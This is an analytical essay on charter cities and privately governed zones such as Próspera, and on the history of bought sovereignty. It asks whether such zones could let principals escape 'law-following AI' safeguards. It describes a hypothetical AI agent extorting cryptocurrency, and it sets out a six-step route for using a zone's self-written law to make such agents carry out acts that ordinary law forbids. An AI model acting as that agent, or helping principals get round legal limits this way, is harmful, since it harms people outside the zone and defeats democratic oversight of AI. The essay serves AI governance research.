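# Charter cities and privately governed zones as places to run AI free of legal limits

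## What special zones are, and why AI that obeys the law might be escaped through them

A special economic zone is an area within a country where special rules replace some of the country's ordinary law. Most zones exist to attract factories and change little besides customs duties and taxes. A few change much more. On the Honduran island of Roatán, a private company founded a zone called Próspera under a 2013 national law, and the company holds powers in the zone's government.

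These more ambitious zones matter for a proposal in AI safety. Several legal scholars want developers to build AI systems that refuse to break the law, even when the person or organisation they work for (the principal) orders them to. But whether an act is illegal depends on the law where it happens, and in some zones a private party helps write that law. A principal with enough money might therefore obtain a law that permits the act, and the AI could then carry it out legally.

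### Layers of law

Zones differ mainly in how much ordinary law they replace. Host states (the countries where zones are located) give up customs and tax rules most readily. An export zone changes only these rules, so a factory there can import parts duty-free, assemble them and ship the product abroad. Mexico's Cámara de Diputados (2015), the lower house of its Congress, published a bill for zones with similar benefits. The president would set the tax benefits by decree, for at least eight years, and a separate customs regime would govern goods entering and leaving. Such measures leave contract law, criminal law and the courts unchanged.

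A financial centre such as the Dubai International Financial Centre replaces commercial law, meaning the rules on companies, contracts and insolvency, and the courts that apply it. Firms there register under the centre's own company law and take their disputes to its own English-language courts, while the criminal law of the United Arab Emirates still applies to everyone inside. This attracts foreign investors because they no longer have to trust the local judges. According to an opinion piece on RealClearWorld (2014), the idea behind the Honduran zones came from this kind of protection, and Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai had sent final appeals to distinguished foreign judges or international arbitration panels. That is an advocate's reading, and Singapore is a sovereign state, not a zone, but it shows what supporters of the Honduran zones hoped to copy.

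The autonomy of the Honduran zones, or ZEDEs (Zones for Employment and Economic Development), extends beyond commercial law to the rest of civil law, including land, employment, building and liability for accidents. According to *Organic Law of Areas of Employment and Economic Development in Honduras*, a summary of the statute by the law firm García & Bodán, each zone has legal personality, may set its own policies and rules, and has autonomous courts with exclusive jurisdiction inside it. However, Article 1 of the statute, the *Ley Orgánica de las Zonas de Empleo y Desarrollo Económico* (2013), makes the zones an inalienable part of Honduras and keeps them under the constitution and the national government in matters of sovereignty, the administration of justice, territory, defence, foreign relations, elections and identity papers.

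States guard criminal law most closely, and Honduras did not hand it over to its zones. Próspera (2021) itself stated that national criminal law is "fully applicable" in the zone, and listed money laundering, human trafficking and terrorism among the offences covered. The powers that Honduras did give the zones are in dispute. According to Criterio.hn's *Honduras* (2024), a Honduran news report, a majority of the Supreme Court declared the decrees behind the zones unconstitutional.

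### Charter cities and company cities

The idea of replacing nearly everything at once owes much to the American economist Paul Romer. In *Why the World Needs Charter Cities*, Romer (2009) proposed city-sized zones governed jointly by several nations. Romer (2010) made the fuller argument in *Technologies, Rules, and Progress*, claiming that bad rules hold poor countries back more than scarce resources or missing technology do. By rules he means ideas about how to structure dealings among people, from land titles to social norms. Countries can copy good rules, as they copy machines, but their political systems often block the change.

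Romer's example is road pricing in Stockholm. Most residents opposed the charge before a seven-month trial, and 52 per cent voted to keep it afterwards. A new city could avoid this dispute by introducing the charge on its first day, because only people willing to pay it would move there. Romer therefore wanted a host country to set aside an essentially uninhabited site, large enough for about ten million people, write new rules for it and let anyone who liked the rules come. His model was Shenzhen, a sparsely populated area that grew to roughly 15 million people after China opened it to market rules and foreign firms.

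In an interview with the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, Romer divided the work of creating a charter city into three roles. A host nation supplies the land, a source nation supplies the people, and a guarantor nation gives assurance that everyone will respect the charter. One country can fill all three roles, and the result then looks like an ordinary zone, but larger and with residents. The scheme also covers more than commercial law. Romer was willing to have foreign police, foreign-run courts and residents who could not vote, as long as the officials in charge answered to voters somewhere. His precedent was postwar Hong Kong under British officials.

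The term "charter city" is now used more loosely, for any new city in a zone whose founding document gives it wide power to set its own rules, whoever governs it. In Romer's version, every party to the charter is a government. In a privately run city, a company takes the government's place and operates the city for profit, usually without an elected council. Private management does not by itself change any law, and many developers own and maintain whole towns under the country's ordinary law. In Próspera, however, the private company that founded the zone, called its promoter, has a share in making the rules as well as an interest in the land.

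That combination matters for AI because the promoter might be the party whose AI the law is supposed to restrain, or might sell its services to that party. It also weakens Romer's argument that a charter city's rules are legitimate because nobody lives under them without choosing to. That argument seems right for a road charge, but it is much less convincing for software that trades, advertises or campaigns over the internet, since the people it affects may never have heard of the zone.

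### AI that refuses to break the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, *Fordham Law Review*, 2025) defines a law-following AI as one that is loyal to its principal only within the bounds of the law. Its developers design it to refuse illegal actions in the principal's service. The article calls the opposite an AI henchman, which breaks the law whenever that is advantageous and otherwise obeys it only for strategic reasons, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by police. In an example from the 2025 preprint, criminals instruct an AI agent to extort cryptocurrency. The agent joins an online group under a false name and waits until a member shows off a holding that has grown from $1,000 to over $100,000. It then identifies him from purchased data and threatens to send fabricated, humiliating images to people he knows unless he hands over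 90% of the holding. A henchman would carry this out, but an equally capable law-following agent would refuse the same orders because extortion is a crime.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect capable agents to find the applicable law, reason about it in ordinary language and keep track of changes to it, so their proposal does not depend on translating statutes into code. This makes the safeguard practical, and it means that an agent's conduct will change when the law does. They care most about core criminal, constitutional and basic tort law, would let an agent run some legal risk, and find the case strongest where AI exercises government power. They are unsure what private users should have to prove before deploying an agent. An escape by a private principal is therefore a problem only if the safeguard binds private principals, either through regulation or because developers sell only law-following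 agents.

Why choose law as the limit, rather than ethics? A large part of the answer is where law comes from. O'Keefe and colleagues point to the legitimacy of democratically enacted laws, and Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of the field, likewise rest its advantages mainly on public and accountable lawmaking. A rule that a company wrote for its own territory may be valid law and still lack the quality that recommended law as a limit. O'Keefe and colleagues do foresee a neighbouring problem, that agents barred from illegal means will hunt for gaps in the law and exploit them before legislators can respond. In a zone the principal would not need to find a gap, having made one. (Which country's law an agent should follow is a separate question, and an open one.)

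### Harm that breaks no law

Making AI obey the law would also leave many problems unsolved, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge when they call legal obedience a lower bound. The clearest example is gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* as a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation in them. No machine seizes power in their account. They argue that these systems serve people tolerably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. In their example, a customer can rely on finding coffee in the shops because many people earn a living by growing, shipping and brewing it, and because the customer also earns a living and can pay for it. If AI did most of the work, money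 would no longer go mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to supply what workers want.

This hypothesis about the future is contested. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Still, an invented case that involves no zone can show how the mechanism would work.

Suppose a freight company loses business to a rival that has handed its scheduling, pricing and purchasing to AI agents. The company does the same, using only law-following agents. It gives its dismissed staff notice and severance pay, files honest accounts and pays its taxes. Other firms copy it because, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that do not. After some years, most government revenue comes from taxes on AI profits, and a government that no longer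 needs its citizens' labour has little incentive to represent them. The firms also spend part of their profits on lawful lobbying against any limit on AI. Citizens end up with much less say over their economy and their state, even though no agent received an order it should have refused.

A disempowering deployment is a use of AI that reduces people's collective control in this way, whether or not it breaks any law. Law-following AI can block only the deployments that some law forbids. The freight company currently has no use for a zone because the law already allows what it is doing. That would change if the legislature reacted, for example by requiring a human to approve every dismissal and every large contract. The company's agents would then refuse to act alone, and the company would have a reason to look for a place where the requirement does not apply. It could lobby for repeal, but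 it would have to win over a whole country. Romer recommended new cities because they avoid the need for such a consensus, and a company could value them for the same reason.

### The escape in six steps

Six things have to happen before the company, or any richer and more ambitious principal, can use a zone to get around a law-following AI.

1. **Obtain law-making power.** The principal, or a promoter working with it, gets from a host state the power to make rules for some territory.
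2. **Write permissive rules.** It uses that power to allow what ordinary law forbids, in the freight company's case dismissals and contracts without human approval. AI may help with the drafting: *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that agents involved in drafting and interpreting law will influence its content.
3. **Keep them.** The rules survive elections, repeal and court rulings for as long as the operation needs them.
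4. **Supply the operation.** Chips, electricity, network connections, AI models, staff and money reach the zone, although many of the suppliers are subject to the law of other states.
5. **Have the AI accept the rules as law.** The agent concludes that the zone's rules govern what it is about to do, and that the act is therefore legal.
6. **Reach people beyond the zone.** The operation affects markets, politics or culture outside the boundary, where nearly everyone lives.

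The escape fails if any one of its six steps fails, so it is less likely to succeed than any single step. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of completing all six would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. These odds are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Partial success can also be enough, since an operation that needs two years can rely on rules that last three.

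## How Próspera obtained its own government and laws

Before Próspera could have its own government, Honduras had to change its constitution to allow such zones, which took two attempts between 2011 and 2013. The founders of a small company registered in Delaware then spent 2016 to 2019 persuading a state committee to let them start a zone and to approve its basic rules. The fullest account of both stages is Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the brief that the company filed in its arbitration against Honduras. It is good for dates and decrees but much less reliable on motives, because it argues the company's case.

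### The first law and its defeat

Honduras had run ordinary customs zones since 1976, but the 2011 plan went much further. Porfirio Lobo had won the presidency after the 2009 coup, in an election that some supporters of the deposed president boycotted. His chief of staff, Octavio Sánchez, came across Romer's talk on charter cities and invited him to Honduras, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2021 blog article *Prospectus On Próspera*. Lobo's party controlled Congress, which amended the constitution and by August 2011 had passed a law for Special Development Regions, or REDs (*Regiones Especiales de Desarrollo*). Each would have had a government separate from the national one.

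Romer wanted a foreign state to run these regions. He left in protest when he learned that officials were negotiating with a private firm without telling him. He believed he headed a committee to keep the process transparent, but the Honduran side said no such committee had ever existed. Investors were already interested by then. Gabriel Delgado, a Guatemalan entrepreneur who later co-founded Próspera, signed a memorandum of understanding for a RED on 4 September 2012.

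Six weeks later, on 17 October, the Supreme Court ruled the scheme unconstitutional, before anyone had created any regions. Astral Codex Ten reports that the vote was four to one and that the court found the scheme a threat to national sovereignty. *Creating the First Honduran ZEDE* (2021), a case study of Próspera by its other founder, Erick Brimen, and co-authors from the company, adds two more grounds, that the REDs lacked democratic accountability and that they were entirely outside the Honduran court system.

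In December 2012 Congress dismissed four Supreme Court justices who had opposed the government and replaced them with supporters, so the next law on zones would go before different judges. The immediate dispute was over a police reform law that the court had also struck down, so the REDs were probably not the only reason for the dismissals. Some consider it unclear whether Congress had the power to do this, and others are very sceptical.

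### The second law

An amendment to the Honduran constitution needs two-thirds of Congress in two successive annual sessions. Congress published the first vote, Decree 236-2012, on 24 January 2013, one day before the new legislative year began, so it could ratify the amendment as early as March. The amendment changed Articles 294, 303 and 329 to let Congress create zones under special regimes and to give their separate courts, legal personality and tax systems a constitutional basis. The organic law, the statute that fills in the detail, followed as Decree 120-2013 on 6 September 2013, less than eleven months after the court's ruling. Brimen and his co-authors count 102 of 128 deputies in favour.

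The new zones, called ZEDEs, met some of the court's objections. Their courts belonged to the national judiciary, and in populated areas a new zone needed a plebiscite and a two-thirds vote in Congress. But the amendment waived both votes where population density was below the rural average. Article 39 of the organic law then placed such areas along the Caribbean coast and the Gulf of Fonseca under the ZEDE regime in advance. A promoter with land in a thinly settled part of Roatán therefore needed approval only from the Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices (CAMP, its Spanish abbreviation).

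Opponents went back to the Supreme Court, and on 26 May 2014 its constitutional chamber unanimously dismissed their challenge. It held that the zones remained part of Honduras, that Congress was exercising sovereignty by creating them, and that nobody had to live in one. The court turned away two more challenges that year on the strength of this ruling. (It reversed itself in 2024.)

Supporters credit the redrafted law for the ZEDEs passing where the REDs had failed, while critics credit the new judges. Congress had changed both the law and the judges between the two rulings, so the outcome does not show which change was decisive. The redrafting made real changes, but the ZEDEs kept most of the autonomy that had made the REDs controversial. Redrafting alone does not easily explain why the court went from a four-to-one vote against the REDs to unanimous approval of the ZEDEs.

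### Founding the zone

Honduras then sought investors. Juan Orlando Hernández, who had led the ZEDE law through Congress, became president in January 2014 and advertised the zones at the UN General Assembly that September. His officials promoted them in the United States, South Korea and Japan. CAMP began taking applications in May 2016.

Brimen, a Venezuelan-born American financier, first travelled to Tegucigalpa, the Honduran capital, that spring as a possible investor in other people's zones. After about six months of legal checks, he had found few promising projects elsewhere, so he decided to build a zone himself and partnered with Delgado. They founded their company in August 2017 with $1.5 million in cash. On 15 December it bought its first parcel, 4.7 acres next to the village of Crawfish Rock.

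The company submitted its formal application on 29 December 2017, and CAMP, meeting at the presidential residence, approved it the same day. The approval was quick because both sides had been working on the text for months, and according to Brimen and his co-authors, CAMP had read drafts and suggested changes. CAMP therefore effectively made its decision in private talks, before there was an application for outsiders to read and contest.

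A five-page memorandum settled the outline of the zone's government in March 2018. In June the company proposed Tristan Monterroso, a pastor from Roatán, as Technical Secretary, the zone's chief executive. Monterroso owned 3 per cent of the company and agreed to put his shares in a blind trust. CAMP appointed him on 21 August. He signed the zone's charter on 23 August, and CAMP approved it the same day at the Honduran embassy in Washington.

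A heavily amended charter followed in September 2019 and named the zone Próspera. By April 2020 the zone had issued 93 rules, but when it opened for business in the spring of 2021, it had about three buildings on 58 acres, according to Astral Codex Ten.

### Who governs Próspera

Honduras designed CAMP and the office of Technical Secretary. The company and CAMP added the rest through the charter.

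| Body | Who appoints it | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| CAMP, 21 members | The president chose the first members and Congress ratified them; CAMP fills later vacancies itself | Congress, by changing the organic law with a two-thirds vote; the Supreme Court |
| Technical Secretary | CAMP, on a proposal from the promoter while density is low and from residents afterwards | CAMP, which can remove the secretary; the Council of Trustees, which must approve new rules |
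| Council of Trustees, 9 seats | The Technical Secretary holds one seat; the promoter fills four; landowners fill four, which later pass to residents | CAMP, for the more important rules; residents, by referendum, once there are 10,000 of them |
| Promoter's veto | It comes with the promoter's four council seats | Nobody in the ordinary procedure; a lower voting threshold can apply for a time in emergencies |
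| Próspera Arbitration Center | The private company that runs the zone's services hires it | Parties can choose another arbitrator by contract; commercial disputes can reach other forums only after arbitration |

The state exercised control through CAMP, though how much CAMP controlled is debatable. Astral Codex Ten reports that its early members included Ronald Reagan's adopted son, the American anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist and a member of the Habsburg family. A standing committee of Hondurans did the work. Sánchez, who had brought Romer to Honduras, sat on that committee, so one of the people behind the policy also helped approve the first zone.

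Under the amended charter, a rule counts as approved if CAMP does not object within a deadline of 15 to 60 days. The two lowest kinds of rule, ordinances and resolutions, do not go to CAMP. Yet the committee refused the company at least once on something important. The founders wanted taxes only on land and sales, but CAMP feared trouble with the national government and a place on the European Union's blacklist of tax havens, so Próspera has an income tax.

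The statute gives the Technical Secretary nearly all executive and rule-making power, as the National Lawyers Guild, an American lawyers' association, complained in 2014. The company's lawyers agreed that this was unwise and got around it by using two of the office's minor powers, to set up trusts and to appoint "ad hoc" secretaries. They made the council a trust and each member besides the Technical Secretary an ad hoc secretary. The organic law requires the Technical Secretary to be Honduran, but Brimen and his co-authors read it as not requiring this of ad hoc secretaries. A promoter's lawyers could thus create a legislature that the statute never mentions, if CAMP agreed.

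A new rule needs two-thirds of the council, or six of nine votes, so the promoter's four members can veto it by voting together. To pass a rule, they need two more votes. Brimen and his co-authors present this as a forced compromise between investors who think in decades and elected members who think about the next election.

That defence assumes that somebody else controls the other five seats. In 2021 the promoter owned all the land in the zone, and landowners fill four of those seats during the transitional phase. On a plain reading, the company could therefore choose eight of the nine members, and it had proposed the ninth. Seven seats were occupied at the time. When the promoter has a conflict of interest, the charter lets it resolve the conflict by showing that the proposed action is commercially reasonable, which is a looser requirement than abstaining from the vote.

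Residents acquire influence in stages:

- At 1,000 residents CAMP may appoint an ombudsman to watch over their rights, and they may replace that person by referendum.
- At 10,000 they may repeal any rule by referendum.
- At urban population density they take over the landowners' four council seats and may nominate the Technical Secretary, whom CAMP still has to accept.
- After 2054 the ombudsman may put amendments to the charter to a referendum, if the council has not allowed one earlier.

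In referendums on ordinary rules, residents can strike down a rule but cannot propose one, an arrangement that the law professor Tom Bell calls "corrective democracy". The company expected 10,000 residents by 2025. Even after every threshold is passed, the promoter keeps its four seats and with them the veto. Brimen and his co-authors write that residents will elect five of the nine members, but that count includes the Technical Secretary, whom residents nominate and CAMP appoints.

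The arbitration centre acts as the zone's civil court. Its senior judges are retired judges from Arizona, and its decisions become public precedents when it acts as the default tribunal. The centre is also a claimant in the company's case against Honduras, so a resident in a dispute with the promoter would by default go before a tribunal whose owner shares the promoter's interests. The organic law also provides for special state courts, whose judges the national judiciary appoints from a list drawn up by CAMP. In April 2019 the company was still proposing candidates for these judgeships.

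### Which Honduran law still applied

Article 8 of the organic law ranks the sources of law in a ZEDE. The constitution comes first and international treaties second, each only so far as it applies there, followed by the organic law, the national laws it lists, and the zone's own rules. Six articles of the constitution (10, 11, 12, 13, 15 and 19) apply in full, and they deal mainly with territory, sovereignty and international law. The national laws listed in Article 41 of the organic law are those on national symbols, the territorial sea and crime, and the criminal code applies unless Congress approves something else.

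Criminal law still applied in Próspera but was hard to enforce. Article 22 requires each zone to set up its own police, prosecutors and prisons, and Próspera had not yet done so in 2021. As a stopgap, the promoter and the service company promised residents in writing to pay penalties if they committed the civil equivalents of assault or fraud.

The company has given different audiences different accounts of how much Honduran law still applied in the zone. Writing for people who build zones, Brimen and his co-authors argued in 2021 that the organic law had implicitly repealed every other kind of national law inside a ZEDE. Four years later, when Honduras Próspera had to convince a tribunal that its investment was lawful, it stressed that the zones remained under the control of Honduran authorities and were no "lawless enclaves". The two statements are compatible, because the state controlled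 the zone by supervising its rules through CAMP but left very few national laws in force there. If Congress had required a human to approve every dismissal, for example, the rule would probably not have bound a firm in Próspera, because labour law is not on the list in Article 41. The zone writes its own labour rules, subject to general guarantees of workers' rights.

### The argument over consent

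Supporters rest their case on consent, as Romer did. Everyone who lives in Próspera signs an Agreement of Coexistence, which commits them to accept the zone's institutions and comes with a bill of rights modelled on the American one. Supporters can also say that nobody lived on the first site when the zone began, a serious point in a country where the state has often taken land by force. Critics reply that the agreement binds only those who sign it and does nothing for neighbours who share the island's roads and water. They add that founding residents agree to a government in which the promoter already holds a veto.

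The second argument is jobs. Próspera set its own minimum wage at 110 per cent of the national one, and in 2017 the government expected the ZEDEs together to create 200,000 jobs over the coming years. But most of those zones did not exist. Brimen and his co-authors also admit that they had expected firms to care more about flexible regulation, which in Próspera lets a business choose which body of rules it will follow.

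The third argument, from Romer, is that a new zone can escape a country's bad institutions. Critics answer that those same institutions created the zones, under two presidents who both left office amid allegations of corruption. Making a law hard for a corrupt government to undo makes it equally hard for an honest one.

The sharpest local dispute concerns Crawfish Rock, an English-speaking village of Hondurans of African descent that borders the zone. Critics complain that nobody consulted the villagers before CAMP approved the project. The ZEDE law did not require this, as Brimen says in his witness statement. Honduras Próspera replies that its managers sought the consent of neighbouring villages and local leaders and offered them work. It also cites letters of support from the mayor of Roatán and the governor of the Bay Islands. The letters date from March and April 2019, more than a year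 after the approval, so they don't show that anyone consulted the villagers beforehand. In 2021 Brimen and his co-authors conceded that they had at first put too little effort into winning over the local community.

The villagers also feared for their land after a drawing on the project's website showed later stages of the development covering part of the village. The company says that CAMP's and the council's regulations forbid any expropriation to enlarge Próspera, and its 2021 plans left the village out. Those regulations did protect the villagers, but they were subordinate to the organic law, and CAMP and the council could amend them. Article 28 of that law let the state take land for a zone's expansion with CAMP's approval.

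The UN human rights office in Honduras objected more broadly that the ZEDEs undermined national sovereignty and citizens' constitutional rights. Supporters point to the 2014 ruling, which rejected both claims, and to CAMP's power to refuse rules. Neither point fully answers the complaint about democracy. CAMP fills its own vacancies, so Honduran voters could not vote its members out, and residents' voting rights depend on population thresholds that a new zone reaches late or never.

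### What a promoter needs

In 2012 Delgado had a signed memorandum and a president and Congress that favoured zones, but the court's ruling left him without one. When he returned with a similar idea in 2016, the court had approved the new law, and within two years he had a zone. Honduras had already passed the constitutional amendment and was advertising for companies to use it, so the company did not have to buy or lobby for it.

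Anyone who wanted such powers for an AI operation would also need a legislature willing to grant them, a court willing to uphold the grant, and several years. In Honduras, the grant took two-thirds votes in two legislative sessions. About three and a half years passed between Brimen's first visit and the amended charter, although the enabling law was already in place when the founders started. Where no such law exists, the process would also include an earlier stage, which in Honduras took five years, from the first RED decree to CAMP's first call for applications.

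## Whether law-making power can be bought: other attempts and what they cost

A principal who needs a law that no state has passed may offer a state money to pass it. Purchasable sovereignty is the idea that a private party can buy a state's law-making power, or the use of it. States have sold parts of their legal authority for more than a century, though usually much smaller parts than the founders of private cities ask for.

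### The theory and its critics

The political economist Ronen Palan explains how this trade began. In *Tax Havens and the Commercialization of State Sovereignty* (2003), he traces tax havens to an older legal problem, not to the growth of taxes and regulation after the Second World War. Markets were becoming international while each state's law remained separate, and lawyers and officials had to fit the two together. One solution was to let a company have its legal home in a different place from its business. In 1929, for example, Britain's highest court held that a company registered in London but run from Cairo was not resident in Britain for tax purposes. Palan writes in *History of tax havens* that the strategy developed piece by piece, often for reasons that had little to do with its later use.

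Once a business could have its legal home in one country and operate in another, small states could sell registration to foreign firms. The yearly fees bring in money the state would not otherwise have had, and the state gives up almost no control over its own people. Most of the harm falls on other countries, which lose taxes or whose rules no longer bind the firm.

*A Market for Sovereign Control* (Blocher and Gulati, 2017), by two American law professors, goes further and proposes a trade in territory itself. It starts from regions whose people believe they would be safer, happier and wealthier under another government. A review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss each other's work, explains the proposal in terms of property law. States now hold their territory under something like a property rule, which lets an owner refuse to sell at any price. The proposal would apply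 a liability rule, which lets someone else take the thing and pay compensation, to states that discriminate against one of their regions. Such a state could no longer prevent the region from leaving, but it would receive compensation at a price set by a global market.

The main historical case in Blocher and Gulati's *Transferable Sovereignty* (2020) is the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as a personal possession. They point out that a forced sale ended his abuses there. When Belgium took over the colony in 1908, it assumed the colony's debts and paid the king 50 million francs. The case supports their claim that a sale can free an oppressed region, but it is much less encouraging about private sovereignty, because the abuser was a private sovereign.

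Other scholars doubt that such a market would work. Gelpern (2017), in *Cinderella Sovereignty*, expects it to cause more suffering than the present system, partly because it would hardly be a market and so would not discipline oppressive governments. Weidemaier (2017) also calls the market thin in his title, *A (Very Thin) Market for Sovereign Control*, and compares the proposal to the novel *Snow Crash*, in which states license sovereignty over small pockets of land as if they were franchises. Knop, in *A Market for Sovereignty?*, describes a conflict within international law, which traditionally lets a state cede territory regardless of what the inhabitants want but also recognises a people's right to self-determination.

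*Friendly and Hostile Deals in the Market for Sovereign Control* (Coyle, 2017) calls a transfer friendly if everyone affected consents and hostile if somebody objects, typically the state that would lose the land. By this definition, a promoter with a willing government still needs the neighbours' consent for the deal to be friendly, and in Crawfish Rock many neighbours did not consent.

Blocher and Gulati's market also gives companies no rights. It is meant to help people who live under a bad government choose a better one, and a firm that wants a law written for its own business is not in that position.

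The historian Quinn Slobodian objects to the whole project because he thinks each zone lets people with money take part of a country out of its voters' control. In *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023), he counts more than 5,400 zones around the world and follows a line of free-market thinkers who admired them for offering capitalism with little or no democracy. Their model was Hong Kong under British rule.

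Slobodian's evidence is stronger on what these thinkers wanted than on how much they got, because most zones are ordinary customs areas, and roughly half of all zones are in China, where the ruling party gave up very little power by creating them. He stresses that states use zones for their own ends. A government that does this can also close a zone, which is a problem for anyone who has paid for one.

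### Territory, leases, statutes and status

A buyer can acquire law in four ways, and the difference between them matters more than the price.

One way to buy law-making power is to buy territory along with the right to govern it. The princely family of Liechtenstein did this when it bought two small lordships in 1699 and 1712, largely to gain a seat in the assembly of the Holy Roman Empire. The emperor united them into a principality in 1719, and the family still reigns there. An ordinary land purchase does not include the right to govern. A company that owns an island in Honduras holds a Honduran land title and is subject to Honduran law there.

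A lease gives the holder control for a time while the owner remains sovereign. Britain governed most of Hong Kong's land under a 99-year lease from China that began in 1898, and it gave up the whole colony when the lease was due to expire. Even though both parties were states, Britain could make law in the leased territory only for as long as the lease lasted.

The third way is to persuade a legislature to pass a statute, which lets the buyer benefit from a rule without governing anything. Citibank did this in South Dakota around 1980, when it was losing money on credit cards because New York limited the interest it could charge. The US Supreme Court had ruled in 1978 that a national bank could charge customers in other states the rate allowed in its home state. South Dakota abolished its limit in 1980 and invited Citibank in, and the bank moved its card business to Sioux Falls. The state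 gained jobs, and Citibank could charge cardholders across the country the rates South Dakota allowed.

Cardholders in other states had no vote in South Dakota, and their own legislatures could do little to protect them. A permissive rule in one small place affected people far away, without a private city or any transfer of law-making power, because federal law required the other states to accept it.

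The last way is to buy a status, such as a company registration or a ship's flag. The state sells the same status to anyone who meets its conditions, and its law then applies to the buyer in other places too.

### Ships' flags

The flag of convenience is the most successful purchase of this kind. A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it, and on the high seas that state's law governs taxes, wages and safety on board. Some states register ships whose owners have no other connection to the state. In 1922 an American line re-registered two passenger ships, the *Reliance* and the *Resolute*, in Panama so they could serve alcohol during Prohibition.

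Liberia built a larger business from the same idea. Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state, set up a company to develop the country, and his associates helped draft a maritime code, which Liberia's legislature passed in 1948. An American-owned company ran the registry, largely from the United States. Shipowners paid an initial fee and an annual tax based on the ship's size. The registry kept operating through Liberia's civil wars between 1989 and 2003, when the government controlled little of its territory. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage.

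Other states accept this because the law of the sea lets each state set its own conditions for granting nationality to ships. A 1958 treaty required a "genuine link" between ship and state, but in 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that other states could not treat a registration as invalid for lack of that link. A 1986 UN convention that would have tightened the requirement never came into force.

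National courts have often deferred to the law of a ship's flag state too. In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled on a case about ships that United Fruit, an American company, owned through a Honduran subsidiary. The ships flew the Honduran flag and had Honduran crews, and the court held that American labour law did not govern the crews' relations with the owner. United Fruit had therefore put part of its workforce outside that law by registering ships in Honduras, decades before anyone proposed a charter city there.

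A foreign flag protects a shipowner much less in another state's ports than at sea. In 1970 the same court applied American law when a sailor was injured on a Greek-flagged ship in an American port, because the owner actually ran the business from New York. Port authorities inspect foreign ships and detain unsafe ones, and since 1990 the United States has made shipowners liable for oil spills in its waters.

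Shipowners are also protected because they can leave. Registering a ship somewhere else is cheap, so a flag state that raised its taxes sharply would lose its customers. Similarly, when New Jersey tightened its company law in 1913, many companies moved their registrations to Delaware, which had copied New Jersey's earlier, looser law. A city can't move, so a promoter who has built one depends on a single government to keep its word.

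### Sealand and Liberland

Other founders looked for places that, in their view, belonged to no state, so that they would not need a seller at all.

Sealand is an anti-aircraft platform that Britain built in the North Sea during the Second World War, about seven miles off the coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it an independent principality. In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs rented it for HavenCo, a company that would keep servers there. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) describes their plan for a "data haven", where customers could publish unpopular material beyond the reach of any government.

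Sealand's independence was doubtful from the start. Britain had extended its territorial waters from three to twelve nautical miles in 1987, which put the platform inside British waters. The Bates family argued that other governments had recognised Sealand in practice, for example by stamping its passports or by sending a diplomat during a hostage crisis there in 1978. Those governments generally say they did not intend to recognise it. In *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Grimmelmann calls this "gotcha" recognition and considers it too formal a view of how law works.

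HavenCo's founders had left Anguilla partly out of concern about the law there. They understood that a business needs a government that will not suddenly change its rules, but Sealand gave them no such assurance. HavenCo attracted only a few customers, mostly online casinos, and quarrelled with the Bates family, which took over the business around 2002. The company had no independent court where it could dispute the takeover. Its website went offline in 2008. The family kept the platform and now sells titles of nobility online.

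Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo had too little law. It needed international law to protect Sealand from Britain, and Sealand's law to protect the company from Sealand. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part V* (2011), he concludes that HavenCo took law too much for granted. A simpler explanation for its failure is that the connection was slow and customers could rent better servers on land for less. Both explanations are probably true. Britain never raided the platform, so nobody found out how well Sealand's claim to independence would have protected HavenCo's customers.

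Liberland's founders spent their money on a site they chose themselves. Vít Jedlička, a Czech politician, proclaimed the republic in April 2015 on about seven square kilometres of empty land on the west bank of the Danube. Croatia and Serbia disagree about their border there, and neither claims this piece, so Jedlička argued that it belonged to nobody and that he could found a state on it. Supporters can earn citizenship through work or donations.

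Croatia does not claim the land, but its police control access to it. They arrested Jedlička when he tried to enter in 2015, and in 2023 Croatian authorities removed buildings that settlers had put up. No member of the United Nations recognises Liberland. It continues as an organisation with online elections and its own cryptocurrency, but its supporters cannot freely live in the territory. Jedlička may have the better argument about who owns the land, but this has made little practical difference because Croatia controls who can enter.

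### Papua New Guinea, Praxis and the Mosquitia

Promoters who negotiate with a government avoid the problem that defeated Liberland, but talks can stop long before anyone passes a law. In 2018 Ledger Atlas, a Silicon Valley company, signed a memorandum of understanding with Papua New Guinea for an economic zone devoted to blockchain, the shared digital record on which cryptocurrencies run. Loop Vanuatu, a Pacific news site, reported that the company would design the zone's operating guidelines and that the proposed site was Finschhafen, a remote coastal district.

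The government promised very little, although the wording sounds as if a private company would write law. Kama reports in *Govt, US tech firm ink deal* that the agreement covered only a feasibility study of three to four months at the investors' expense. Charles Abel, the deputy prime minister, said that the state had not yet committed to anything. There seems to be no public record of what the study found or of a blockchain zone opening in Finschhafen. Ledger Atlas apparently paid for a study and received the chance to make a proposal.

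Papua New Guinea later created zones on its own terms, setting up a state authority for them under the *Special Economic Zones Authority Act 2019*. In July 2025 the government published a *Special Economic Zone License* that made a private company, Sea Park Development Limited, the exclusive developer and operator of one zone. The licence lets the company pass its rights and duties to others, including subcontractors. But an exclusive right to build and run a zone is a commercial monopoly and does not by itself include the power to make law.

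Praxis has had far more money but no territory. Dryden Brown and Charlie Callinan founded it in 2019 to build a new city with its own institutions, at first somewhere on the Mediterranean, and it raised about $19 million from investors in its first years. In October 2024 it announced $525 million in further financing, available as it met milestones. Brown travelled to Greenland that year to explore a purchase, and in 2025 the company proposed a city for space and defence companies near a military base in California. At the end of 2025 it had no city, and no government had given it special powers.

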